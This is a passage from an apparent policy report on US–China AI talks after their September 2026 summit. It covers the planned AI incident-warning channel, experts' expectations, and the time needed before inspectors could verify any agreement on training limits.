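The two governments have not publicly discussed anything like either proposal. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government uses "AI Dialogue". The quoted passages do not mention training limits, chip counts or inspections.

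On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Bessent did not mention verification in the reported remarks.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents but nothing as broad as joint rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the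 most that relations between the two countries would allow.

Such a channel could still help with a later agreement. Confirming a violation was the slowest part of detection in the earlier estimates, and it would go faster if engineers on both sides already knew each other and had agreed on how to describe a problem. But Alexander says the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to get ready, so inspectors probably couldn't start using it before the end of 2027, even if the talks turned to verification immediately.
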